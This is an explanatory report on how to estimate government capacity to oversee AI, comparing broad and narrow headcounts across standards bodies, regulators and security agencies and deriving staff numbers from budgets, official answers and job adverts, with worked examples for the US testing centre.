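# Counting government capacity to oversee AI across standards bodies, regulators and security agencies

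## Why the number of AI overseers is disputed

AI oversight is the work public officials do to examine, test, set rules for or act against AI systems that other people build or use. Few agencies publish how many of their staff do this work, and estimates of the total differ widely. In the United States, for example, a few dozen federal officials test the most capable AI models, while many federal agencies work on AI in some way, so estimates can differ depending on which work they count.

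The first statement refers to one office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The office is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. ABC News called it "tiny" in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the think tank IFP's figures for its budget and cost per post suggest it could pay for a few dozen people at most.

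The second statement is equally well supported. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a fellowship organisation's June 2026 guide for job-seekers, covers the White House, the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the State Department and the export control office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that tests AI for national security risks; by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on AI in the federal government, mostly the government's own use of it.

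One of these statements counts people and the other counts organisations. In a list of organisations, an agency with one part-time AI specialist counts the same as an agency with a hundred. The kind of work also differs. Testers at CAISSI examine models that companies have built, while several of the offices on Horizon's map mainly help their own departments adopt AI or buy computing power for it. Officials who do that work are users of AI, even if their department also has oversight duties.

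### Terms

Oversight capacity is the public staff available to examine, test, set rules for or act against AI that others develop or use. The US road safety agency has such staff for cars. According to ABC News, they put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls, publish what they learn and set national standards. Mechanics who service the government's own vehicles also work on cars for the state, but they don't count as oversight capacity. Capacity is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that.

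Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is the model behind the newest paid version of a leading chatbot, which can write software, explain a contract and plan a holiday. A spam filter is not frontier AI, however many people rely on it. A model stops being frontier AI when better ones overtake it, and an official who keeps testing the old model is then no longer counted as a frontier tester.

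Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, for example through AI-aided biological or cyber attacks or through loss of human control over AI systems. Many people could die if a chatbot guided an amateur through growing a dangerous virus or helped an attacker shut down a country's hospital computers. The term does not cover smaller harms, such as a customer losing money because a chatbot misstated a shop's refund policy.

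Two further terms describe where overseers work. A dedicated body is a public body or unit created to deal with AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISSI. A company may give CAISSI's staff access to test a new chatbot model before putting it on sale. Dispersed capacity is the AI staff inside agencies whose main purpose is something else. It includes, for example, an official at a medical regulator who checks software that looks for tumours in X-rays.

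Work on catastrophic AI risk and work on ordinary harm are not split neatly between dedicated bodies and other agencies. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, one of the centre's teams studies how people use AI in real workflows and how much more productive it makes them, which has little to do with mass harm. The US nuclear weapons laboratories were not founded to oversee AI, but they have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Horizon names them as a possible site for classified testing of models. A count limited to dedicated bodies would therefore include some staff who do not work on catastrophic risk and leave out some who do.

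It helps to separate two totals. The broad count covers all FTEs whose main job is overseeing AI, whatever the risk. The narrow count covers only FTEs spent on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, in any agency.

### What the agencies do

Most of the people who could be counted as AI overseers work in five kinds of agency. Standards and testing bodies develop ways to measure AI systems, write guidance and voluntary standards, and test models, often by agreement with the companies that make them. Sector regulators apply the rules of one industry, such as medicine, cars or banking, to the AI used in it. Competition and data-protection authorities act against companies, including AI developers, that abuse their market power or mishandle personal information. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews generative AI services before public release and polices their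 output. Defence and security agencies study how hostile states and criminals could use AI, protect networks against those uses, and test some models, while also using AI in their own operations.

The five kinds of work vary greatly in how much they bear on catastrophic risk, and so do jobs within each kind. For example, two banking supervisors may share a job title even though one checks whether a lender's software treats applicants fairly and the other prepares banks for AI-aided cyberattacks.

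### Neglectedness

People who try to work out where money and careers do the most good commonly ask how large a problem is, how far extra effort would reduce it, and how neglected it is, meaning how few people or resources it receives for its size. The dispute matters partly because the answer to the last question depends directly on a headcount.

This argument assumes diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem do the most valuable work, and later arrivals take on what remains. A common simplification treats progress as proportional to the logarithm of the number of people, *N*. Each doubling of the workforce then brings the same amount of progress, and one more person adds progress roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

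The choice of *N* can change what a donor decides to fund. Suppose a country has 100 people in dedicated bodies, all working on catastrophic risk, and 1,900 other AI overseers spread across its regulators and security agencies. A donor who counts only the dedicated bodies sets *N* at 100 and concludes that governance has almost no staff. A donor who counts everyone sets *N* at 2,000 and concludes that governance is much better staffed and that, by the same formula, one more person adds a twentieth as much. Although the two donors agree on every fact, the first may pay to train future officials while the second moves on to another problem.

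Neither figure is the narrow count, which depends on the share of their time that dispersed staff spend on catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the catastrophic-risk share). If that share is 5%, they contribute 95 FTEs and the narrow count is 195, so a newcomer adds about half as much as the first donor thought. If it is 1%, they contribute 19 FTEs and the first donor was nearly right. When the dispersed workforce is large, a small error in the share can change the total by more than a careful headcount of the dedicated bodies can correct.

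Most published arguments about US capacity conclude that it is scarce. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists judges current government capacity insufficient for extreme threats from frontier AI and proposes a much larger version of the Commerce Department's centre. Even Horizon, whose map shows how many offices are involved in AI oversight, starts from an "urgent shortage" of government staff with the right expertise. Horizon recruits people for such posts and so has an interest in describing a shortage. Still, its map is compatible with one, because an office can have AI tasks without having anyone with the skills to carry them out.

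The 1/*N* rule also has limits. It suits people who do interchangeable work, which overseers often do not. Members of the testing taskforce that NIST describes share subject knowledge and equipment. A software engineer who tests whether a model can help to make a pathogen needs a biologist to judge the answers, so hiring a biologist at a health agency may make the next engineer more useful, whereas the formula implies that each addition makes the next less useful. Diminishing returns may also set in late. IFP considers testing models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted) to be an open research problem, on which staff numbers could grow much further before each addition helped noticeably less.

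A headcount also gives the same weight to an official who can only advise as to one who can order a company to stop. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credits the centre with some of the best technical talent in Washington but says that neither AI companies nor the rest of the government have any legal duty to heed it. If advice is ignored, another adviser may add less capacity than even a very small *N* would suggest, and a change in the law may add more.

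Headcounts are also used in arguments about advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an online essay, puts US AI safety at about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and concludes that the field invests too little in persuading policymakers. Government officials who test AI models fit neither category well. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio and seem to strengthen the case for more advocates, even though some of them spend part of their time briefing the same policymakers that advocates would try to persuade.

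### Different users, different counts

Governments usually plan a budget by starting with tasks. IFP used this method for the Commerce Department's centre. It took the duties assigned by the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, estimated the staff each would require, and added the cost of computing, contractors and overheads. It made one estimate for a minimal centre and another for a centre able to do everything asked of it. The useful number for a budget is the gap between the staff required and the staff in post. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre a basis in law, made a similar judgement without calculating the staff and costs. FedScoop reported that he said the centre would need about five times the annual sum in his bill.

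Budget planners have to count support staff, whom other users would leave out, because the budget must cover their salaries too. IFP allows for one member of support staff to every six to ten technical staff. Planners also need to know about some of the dispersed staff. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers together with departments that already have the experts, which would reduce the number it has to hire. Planners therefore need to know about weapons scientists at Energy Department laboratories, but not about officials who review recruitment software.

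A single total can hide gaps between functions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) divides the government's task into situational awareness (knowing what AI systems can do), policy agility (changing policy quickly) and incident response (dealing with emergencies). A government could have plenty of people for one of these and almost nobody for another, and model testers are poor substitutes for lawyers who can draft an emergency order.

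Emergency planners need a different list, because the people they would call on may not oversee anything today. Labrador, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, proposes a reserve of technical experts from inside and outside government who would hold security clearances in advance and could be called up in a crisis. According to Horizon, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the federal personnel office a similar task. Members of such a reserve would not add to either the broad or the narrow count until they were called up. Planners would also want to know about redeployable staff, meaning overseers who do other AI work now but could move to frontier risks within a stated time. Which of them would be useful depends on the emergency. Horizon says the current US agencies are in the lead because frontier models transformed cyber security first, and it expects offices with experience of biological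 incidents to take a larger role if biology is next.

Donors who want to know what difference extra money would make would naturally start with the narrow count, but it isn't enough because they cannot pay directly for more civil servants. Private money supports government capacity indirectly, through routes such as fellowships and training. IFP supports a bill that would add another route by creating a foundation through which philanthropies and companies could assist NIST. Until such a route exists, there may be little for a donor to fund even at a badly understaffed agency.

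For someone choosing a job, a count of vacancies is more useful than a count of staff. If one more capable person helps most where few people already work, a very small testing centre is an excellent place to go, but only if it is hiring. NIST's careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, listed every CAISI team as not hiring. A larger agency with open posts may be the better choice, even if most of its work concerns other risks.

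All of these users need to know when the count was made. Six months before Horizon drew up its map, the US Treasury had very little to do with AI policy. By June 2026 it had the lead on a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a role in deciding how to measure the cyber abilities of frontier models. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do this work.

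## Deciding which staff to include

Two people counting the same agencies will get the same total only if they include the same staff. Asking the following four questions in order will decide most cases.

1. Does the person oversee AI that others make or use, or help their own agency to use it?
2. Is AI their main job?
3. Does the work concern frontier models?
4. Does it concern catastrophic risk?

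The broad count includes anyone whose main job is overseeing other people's AI. The narrow count includes only the hours they spend on frontier models and catastrophic risk. If an official spends Monday testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack and the rest of the week reviewing recruitment software, only Monday's hours go into the narrow count.

### Using AI or overseeing it

The question about an agency's own use of AI comes first because it excludes the most people. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, five times as many as in 2023.

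These inventories describe AI that the agencies use themselves, so they are a poor starting point for a headcount, even though they are official, long and sorted by agency. The Justice Department, for example, reported 170 uses that support law enforcement. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes a programme at the Department of Veterans Affairs that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. The people who run it have no authority over AI that anyone else builds or uses.

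An inventory entry doesn't correspond to a member of staff either. Contractors helped develop the system in about 63% of the roughly 1,600 entries for 2025 that record who developed it. Assuming two officials per entry would give a count of more than 7,000 AI staff, hardly any of whom would be overseers.

Brookings found just over 1,600 federal job listings since 2016 that mention AI skills. Some came from a Biden administration hiring drive that sought both people to build and train models and people to test them or study the legal side of misuse. The total does not show how many jobs were of each kind.

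Chief AI officers are a harder case, because their work does include oversight. Langevin compares the White House rules for government AI issued in 2024 with their 2025 replacements. Under both, the officers' duties cover only the AI that their own agency uses. For example, they can waive a required safeguard, and the newer rules also let them approve small pilot projects with lighter checks. Some officers also hold an unrelated portfolio, so AI may not be their main job.

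Team names can also be misleading. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the federal government's shared IT and purchasing, has an AI Safety team. The team reviews the agency's own high-impact uses of AI, so its members do not count as overseers.

It makes sense to leave out an official who tests a contractor's chatbot before her department buys it. Although she examines AI that someone else made, her findings decide only what her own department uses, and the contractor can sell the same chatbot to everyone else. A GAO auditor who inspects another department's system belongs in the broad count if AI is his main job, because he examines AI that others use and reports to Congress.

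### Main jobs, frontier models and catastrophic risk

The question about main jobs keeps the broad count from eventually including every inspector who ever comes across AI. Half of a person's working time is a reasonable threshold for a main job. It would include a medical-device reviewer who spends three days a week on AI software but not a colleague who sees one such product a month.

The threshold leaves some relevant work out of the narrow count. If five weapons scientists each spend one day a week testing frontier models, together they do one FTE of highly relevant work, but none of them is counted because AI is not their main job. A careful counter will report these hours in a note beside the totals. Where agencies keep no record of them, the narrow count will be slightly too low.

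The question about frontier models excludes many overseers at sector regulators. Someone may work full time checking software that looks for tumours in X-rays, but that software is not frontier AI. Other officials work on frontier models but not on catastrophic risk. For example, an investigator may look into why a bank's chatbot, built on a leading model, gave customers the wrong interest rate.

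A government biologist may study software that only designs proteins. This work stays out of the narrow count because the software isn't general-purpose, even though it might help someone cause mass harm. A reader concerned about biological attacks of any kind would want to see the work listed separately.

### From the questions to the totals

Suppose that body *i* has *N*ᵢ overseers, measured in FTEs, and a catastrophic-risk share of *s*ᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. Then, with Σ meaning "add up over all the bodies":

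- broad count = Σ *N*ᵢ
- narrow count = Σ (*N*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ)

The table applies these formulas to an invented country with three bodies. Every figure in it is made up.

| Body (invented) | Overseers (*N*) | Share (*s*) | *N* × *s* | Redeployable within three months | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 20 | None | Before release, by agreement |
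| Privacy regulator | 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Fines and orders on personal data | During investigations |
| Security agency | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 40 | None | Some, through the institute |
| Total | 360 | | 80 | 65 | | |

The broad count is 360 and the narrow count is 80. The security agency supplies more than half of the broad count but only an eighth of the narrow count. If its true share *s* were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the narrow count would rise to 100 without anyone being hired or moved. Agencies rarely publish these shares, so *s* is an estimate and needs a range.

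Neither formula adds the 65 redeployable staff, because they are already part of the 360 and adding them to the 80 would count planned work as current work. The time needed to redeploy them also matters. A security analyst who tests software and holds a clearance might move within weeks, but most privacy lawyers would need much longer to become useful testers of dangerous capabilities.

Legal powers and access are best kept out of the staff total. If staff who can only advise were given half weight, for example, the institute's 70 FTEs would become 35. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell whether the institute needed more people or a stronger law, and there is no evidence for how much weight advisory staff should get.

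*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing regimes in nine industries, including aviation and the cyber security of nuclear plants, to work out what public auditors of advanced AI would need. It distinguishes between capacity (staff and money), competence (expertise) and access to information, and an auditor can have plenty of one but little of another.

Separate columns also show which bodies lack the power to act on their findings, a common weakness that a weighted total would hide. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined AI rules in places outside the United States and China that host no frontier developer, and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies had been given this power. A multiplier of zero for missing powers would remove these bodies from the count,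 even though their test results may still influence ministers and companies.

### The case for a broad count

Britain and the United States both leave much of their AI oversight to existing agencies. In 2023 the UK government decided against creating an AI regulator and asked the regulators it already had to apply common principles in their own fields. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, still describe the UK as relying on sectoral regulators, and they note that US agencies use powers derived from existing law. A count that excluded these agencies would omit people both governments have assigned to oversee AI.

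Heads of American agencies have made the same point about their own powers. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement that existing law covers automated systems. The CFPB added in May that anti-discrimination law applies to the complex algorithms lenders use.

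In *Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?* (2023), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, uses such cases to argue against the belief that nobody governs AI. He points to 2.1 million federal employees and 434 federal departments, and complains that people who propose new AI regulators ignore "all that regulatory capacity". Several of the agencies he lists can order a recall, which the Commerce Department's testing centre cannot do. In February 2023 the road safety agency used that power to make Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles.

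Thierer's examples are better evidence than his total. The 2.1 million people in his total include park rangers and hospital nurses, and almost none of them would count as overseeing other people's AI. The recall shows that an agency founded for another purpose can force a change in an AI system already in use, so that agency's AI specialists clearly belong in a broad count.

Advocates of more regulation have used much the same argument. Axios' *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers* (June 2024) reported that two groups, one of them the progressive Center for American Progress, had urged agencies in a study to examine what they could do without new legislation. Thierer wants to know whether existing agencies are coping before Congress adds to them, while these groups wanted the agencies to do more. Either way, the staff of existing agencies are part of the country's oversight capacity.

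The idea has also become federal policy. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and instead to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. R Street's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* notes this with approval.

These examples mostly concern particular uses of AI, but some older powers apply directly to frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys them. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, allowed the president to collect information from industry for national defence. Under a 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department used it to require developers of powerful models to report on training, the security of model weights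 (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The department also administers export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The survey gives the broad case less support than its length suggests. It includes doubtful powers to give as complete a picture as possible. It also gives "no" as the short answer to whether existing powers could provide a full regime for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models.

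According to the survey, the Defense Production Act let agencies train a reserve of outside executives for national emergencies, but the reserve had no active units at the time of writing. A legal power to call people up therefore does not increase the number of redeployable staff until an agency has recruited them.

### The case for a narrow count

Writers who want a separate count for frontier risk base their case on how general-purpose models work. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. Because one model serves many purposes, no single product reveals all its capabilities. A bank supervisor may see a lending tool and a health regulator a diagnostic assistant, both built on the same model, and neither will learn whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

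The rules that most regulators apply have the same gap. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Enforcement therefore tends to begin after harm occurs. That may be tolerable for a biased lending tool, which a regulator can correct while the bank compensates its customers, but it is a poor way to deal with a risk of mass deaths. CNAS (2023) similarly argued that frontier models develop new capabilities unpredictably and need dedicated safeguards on top of sector rules.

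Expertise is the other part of the case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, say that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) has the government's deepest AI expertise, which most other agencies "sorely lack". They also doubt that security agencies could replace it, because those agencies know their own fields well but tend towards secrecy, struggle to adapt to commercial technology and have had little involvement in domestic regulation. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the department set up the centre, and may be inclined to rate it highly. Still, the claim about other agencies fits the shortage that Horizon describes.

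Some of the work also takes more specialists than a general regulator could spare. Stein and colleagues assume that a demanding test of a model or of a developer's security could need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Testers may also need to see inside a model rather than just use it as a customer would. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no private market in independent checks exists yet, so the government will at first have to supply them itself.

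Supporters of a broad count reasonably reply that testers without legal powers can find a danger but be unable to act on it, as the bodies in the twenty-jurisdiction study show. A catastrophe would also strike particular sectors. Bank supervisors would have to deal with an AI-aided attack on payment systems, and health agencies with an engineered outbreak, whether or not anyone had listed them as frontier specialists.

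The opposing argument is that a government can have a power without having people who use it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recount that the government abandoned its planned reporting rule for frontier developers after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. They discuss Thierer's position directly and accept that early regulation often goes wrong. But they reject waiting until national security problems appear, because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design suitable legal powers. They also point out that a government that divides responsibility for AI among many agencies needs secure ways to share information in place before an emergency. Otherwise, staff who could help may learn of the danger too late.

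Even the White House framework treats frontier models as a partly separate problem. It relies on existing regulators but also asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what these models can do. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that sector regulators would cover companies' deployment of AI, but nobody at federal or state level would regulate the development of frontier models.

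Much of this argument comes from using one total where the other is needed. The broad count measures how many public staff are available to apply rules to AI across the economy. It is the right figure for testing Thierer's claim that AI is far from unregulated, or for planning how many officials would need training after a new AI law. The narrow count measures current work on preventing mass harm from frontier models, so it is the right figure for arguments about neglectedness. In the invented country, the 1/*N* rule makes a newcomer's contribution 4.5 times as large with the narrow count of 80 as with the broad count of 360.

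### How earlier counts drew the line

People who have tried to count the AI safety workforce have faced similar choices. In January 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide (90% interval 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing the chances of an existential catastrophe from AI, one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It estimated that about 800 more worked in complementary roles such as support, though the calculation behind that figure gave a range of 2 to 2,357.

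*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gives three estimates based on different lists of organisations and researchers. It counts only time that seemed to go directly to reducing existential risk. It excludes people still training for such work and "indirect" work, such as AI ethics research that might also reduce existential risk. The central figures were 151, 100 and 81 FTEs for governance and strategy, and 196, 580 and 267 for technical research. Their geometric means are about 107 and 312, which add up to close to the published total of 400.

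Estimating how many of an organisation's FTEs are relevant in effect means multiplying *N* by a guessed *s*. The 80,000 Hours estimate divides direct work into technical research, governance and strategy research, and advocacy, with no separate category for public officials. An official who enforces rules or tests models for a government fits none of these categories well. This omission mattered less in January 2023, before the UK had set up its institute.

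A September 2025 survey of the field listed 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs, including government bodies such as the European AI Office with 50, the UK AI Security Institute with 25 and CAISI with 10. A separate list of technical organisations included another 50 FTEs at the UK institute. Together, the three bodies accounted for 135 of roughly 1,100 FTEs, or about 12%. Neither list included a medicines regulator, a competition authority or an intelligence agency, so the government part of the survey was close to a count of dedicated AI bodies.

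The survey's 2022 edition also gave a total of 400. This only weakly confirms the 80,000 Hours figure, because 80,000 Hours used that edition for one of its three estimates.

Critics of the 2025 survey said it overcounted in some places and undercounted in others. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected to the centre's listing of 25 FTEs, suggesting that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would leave about six. The survey's author replied that the figures for non-technical organisations relied on guesses about what fraction of each was relevant, and that some guesses may have been too high. Another commenter thought the total was too low because many people do AI safety work at organisations that don't use the label. In a count of government capacity, the first complaint would be about *s* and the second about bodies missing from the list.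 Publishing *N* and *s* separately for every body lets critics correct either one.

A comment on the 80,000 Hours estimate raised a different problem. The commenter feared that a tally of people "directly" working on existential risk would imply that other AI researchers did not count, even when their work was technically indistinguishable. Officials might object in the same way. For example, a financial supervisor who prepares banks for AI-aided cyberattacks could reasonably complain if whoever did the count gave her whole agency a share of zero without asking what she did.

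National scorecards mostly avoid such guesses because they do not count staff. Some also measure something other than oversight. *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025) ranks 193 countries by how prepared their governments are to use AI in public services, so a high-ranking government may have many skilled users and very few overseers. Prabhakar and colleagues assess regulation, but they score countries' written policies and do not estimate how well anyone enforces them.

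The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is closer to the subject. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks. One item covers whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body, and another covers whether it has a permanent body or dedicated post for AI governance. A country with one such post and an AI training programme for civil servants earns a B for organisation and resources, and would still earn a B if it hired a thousand more overseers and changed nothing else.

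## Getting staff numbers from budgets, job titles and official answers

Both totals depend on *N*, the number of overseers at each body. Few agencies publish this number, so researchers usually have to work it out from documents that officials wrote for other purposes. The sources, from most to least reliable, are answers to legislators; annual reports and staffing plans; budget requests; organisation charts; and job adverts and professional profiles. Answers to legislators usually describe people already in post, whereas adverts describe people an agency hopes to hire.

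### Official answers

The most useful answers come from questions that name a unit and ask for its staff. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many European Commission officials worked on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission replied that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. That split could not be worked out from the Office's structure. The Commission lists six units, and dividing 140 people equally among them would give the safety unit about 23.

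A broader question can produce several numbers. In February 2024 the UK government received a parliamentary question about how many civil servants worked on its register of AI risks. According to the minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ten officials worked in the team that owned the register, within a group of roughly 200 that covered AI policy and what was then the AI Safety Institute. At least 15 other departments had teams working on AI risks in their own fields, but the minister's department held no staff numbers for them. Using 10 or 200 as the national figure leaves out those teams, whose size is unknown.

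Official answers can also use old data. When the Bishop of St Albans asked in 2025 about government cyber security roles, the minister reported 251 vacancies and 295 contractors. Both numbers came from a 2023 survey that the government repeats every two years, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about government cybersecurity roles* (2025). A staff count taken from a list of posts will be too high if the list includes vacancies, and one taken from a payroll will be too low if the payroll omits contractors.

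A reorganisation can make staff impossible to trace. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had about 32.9 FTEs at the end of the 2023–24 financial year. In October 2025, the minister was asked where equivalent staff now worked and replied that the department had disbanded the unit and moved its functions into other policy teams, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Its staff may still be doing the same work, but no published figure covers them.

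### Annual reports and staffing plans

Annual reports are official and regular, but departments choose which numbers to publish in them. DSIT, the UK science department, wrote in its 2025–26 report that the AI Security Institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, a figure that excludes the institute's other employees. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute said it had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Some of the others are support staff, but only a few dozen if the ratio IFP uses for such bodies applies. Taking 100 as the total would therefore miss many policy and other specialists.

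Staffing plans can also mislead because they include unfilled posts. One example is the UK's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, although it builds AI tools for government rather than overseeing AI. Trendall (2024) reported in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* that the unit began with 30 employees and had 43 by September 2024, against an agreed 70. Using the planned figure would have overstated its size by more than 60%. A month later, the minister explained that recruitment had paused before the general election (Parallel Parliament, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

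The tense of a verb may be the only sign that a figure is a plan. In March 2025, the Greek version of the European Commission's page on the AI Office said the Office "will employ" over 140 people, while the reply to Müller said it already employed that many. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Office plans to hire another 53. A count should exclude them until they start.

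### Budget requests

US agencies report full-time equivalents (FTEs) in their budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* explains the calculation. An agency adds up the paid hours its employees work in a year and divides by 2,080, so someone who joins full time halfway through the year counts as half an FTE. An office that is hiring quickly will therefore have more people at the end of the year than its annual FTE figure suggests.

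A budget request is also only a president's proposal, which Congress may refuse. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget*, a series on the spending and staff of US regulators, reports that the 2018 request proposed cutting the Environmental Protection Agency from 15,500 employees to 11,689. The next year's request proposed almost the same cut, to 3,838 below the agency's estimated 2018 level. The first cut had evidently not happened, so anyone who used the 2018 request as a headcount would have been wrong by nearly 4,000 people.

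### Charts, adverts and profiles

Organisation charts help identify the right units but seldom give their size. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) showed AI work in both the testing centre and its Information Technology Laboratory, but gave no staff numbers for either. A count of only the centre's staff would miss the laboratory, where some people also write AI guidelines and standards.

Job titles can be a poor guide to the number of AI staff. The centre advertised a post that NIST called "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)". Many people who maintain office networks are also called IT specialists, so a search of personnel records for "AI" could miss the scientist, and a search for "IT specialist" would find thousands of irrelevant employees.

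A job advert does not show that anyone holds the post. In January 2024 the UK institute advertised for someone to "build and lead" a team on loss of control, according to WiredGov. That wording suggests that much of the team did not yet exist. The same notice had an entry for research engineers to work across all the institute's teams, so that one entry may have covered several jobs.

Profiles on professional networking sites can identify specialists whose job titles do not show their expertise. But former employees may not update their profiles, contractors may name the agency where they work instead of the firm that pays them, and people with secret jobs may have no profile. The watchdog group Open The Books reported that federal records withheld the names of 383,000 people at 56 agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cost of bureaucracy exploded under Biden, report shows*. Records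 without names may still show the number of posts, but a counter cannot use them to spot the same person on two lists. If an agency also keeps its totals secret, the count should give it a wide range rather than zero.

### Turning a budget into a headcount

When a body publishes its budget but not its staff numbers, dividing the budget by the cost of one full-time equivalent (FTE) gives a rough count of the posts the body can fund. IFP's 2026 costing of the US centre, now called CAISI, provides the figures needed for this calculation.

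IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000 for each FTE. It then adds 10% for other overhead, and on top of that sum 10% for contracts and 8% for computing:

- staff and overhead: $350,000 × 1.10 = $385,000
- with contracts and computing: $385,000 × 1.18 = $454,300

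A budget of $10 million therefore pays for about 22 FTEs, $15 million for about 33, and $84 million for about 185.

Both of the smaller sums are for the existing centre. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a one-off $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, so IFP put its budget at about $15 million. The loan predates the AI Action Plan and had a narrower purpose. In November 2026, after the loan period had ended, ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The loan had made up about a third of the $15 million, so about 11 of the 33 posts depended on temporary money.

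Staff estimates can easily use the wrong budget line. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request to House appropriators for more money, says Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. Dividing the $55 million by $454,300 per post would give 121 posts, but most of them would belong to other parts of NIST.

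IFP describes two scenarios for a larger budget. The limited version would fund about 57 FTEs for $26 million a year. They would test new models for the most serious dangers, write baseline standards and do basic research on foreign AI, but would have little time to work with industry or other countries. In the equipped version, which costs $84 million, the centre would carry out every task the Action Plan gives it. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the limited version, but it prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos.

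The figure of 185 may be slightly high. IFP's costs for the four main areas of work add up to $52 million, which would pay for about 149 people if all of it went on staff. Adding one support worker for every six to ten people brings the total to between 164 and 174. IFP describes the $84 million as an upper figure in its detailed costing.

Salaries make a larger difference. The table keeps IFP's other assumptions and changes only the average salary.

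| Annual budget | FTEs at $150,000 | FTEs at $195,200 (IFP) | FTEs at $230,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| $15 million | 43 | 33 | 28 |
| $26 million | 74 | 57 | 48 |
| $84 million | 240 | 185 | 156 |

IFP uses one salary for everyone and acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. These errors partly cancel out. The multiplier of 1.8 has a stronger basis because it comes from NIST's ratio of internal running costs to salaries. Open The Books adds only 30% to federal pay, to cover benefits alone. With a multiplier of 1.3, $10 million would appear to fund 30 FTEs.

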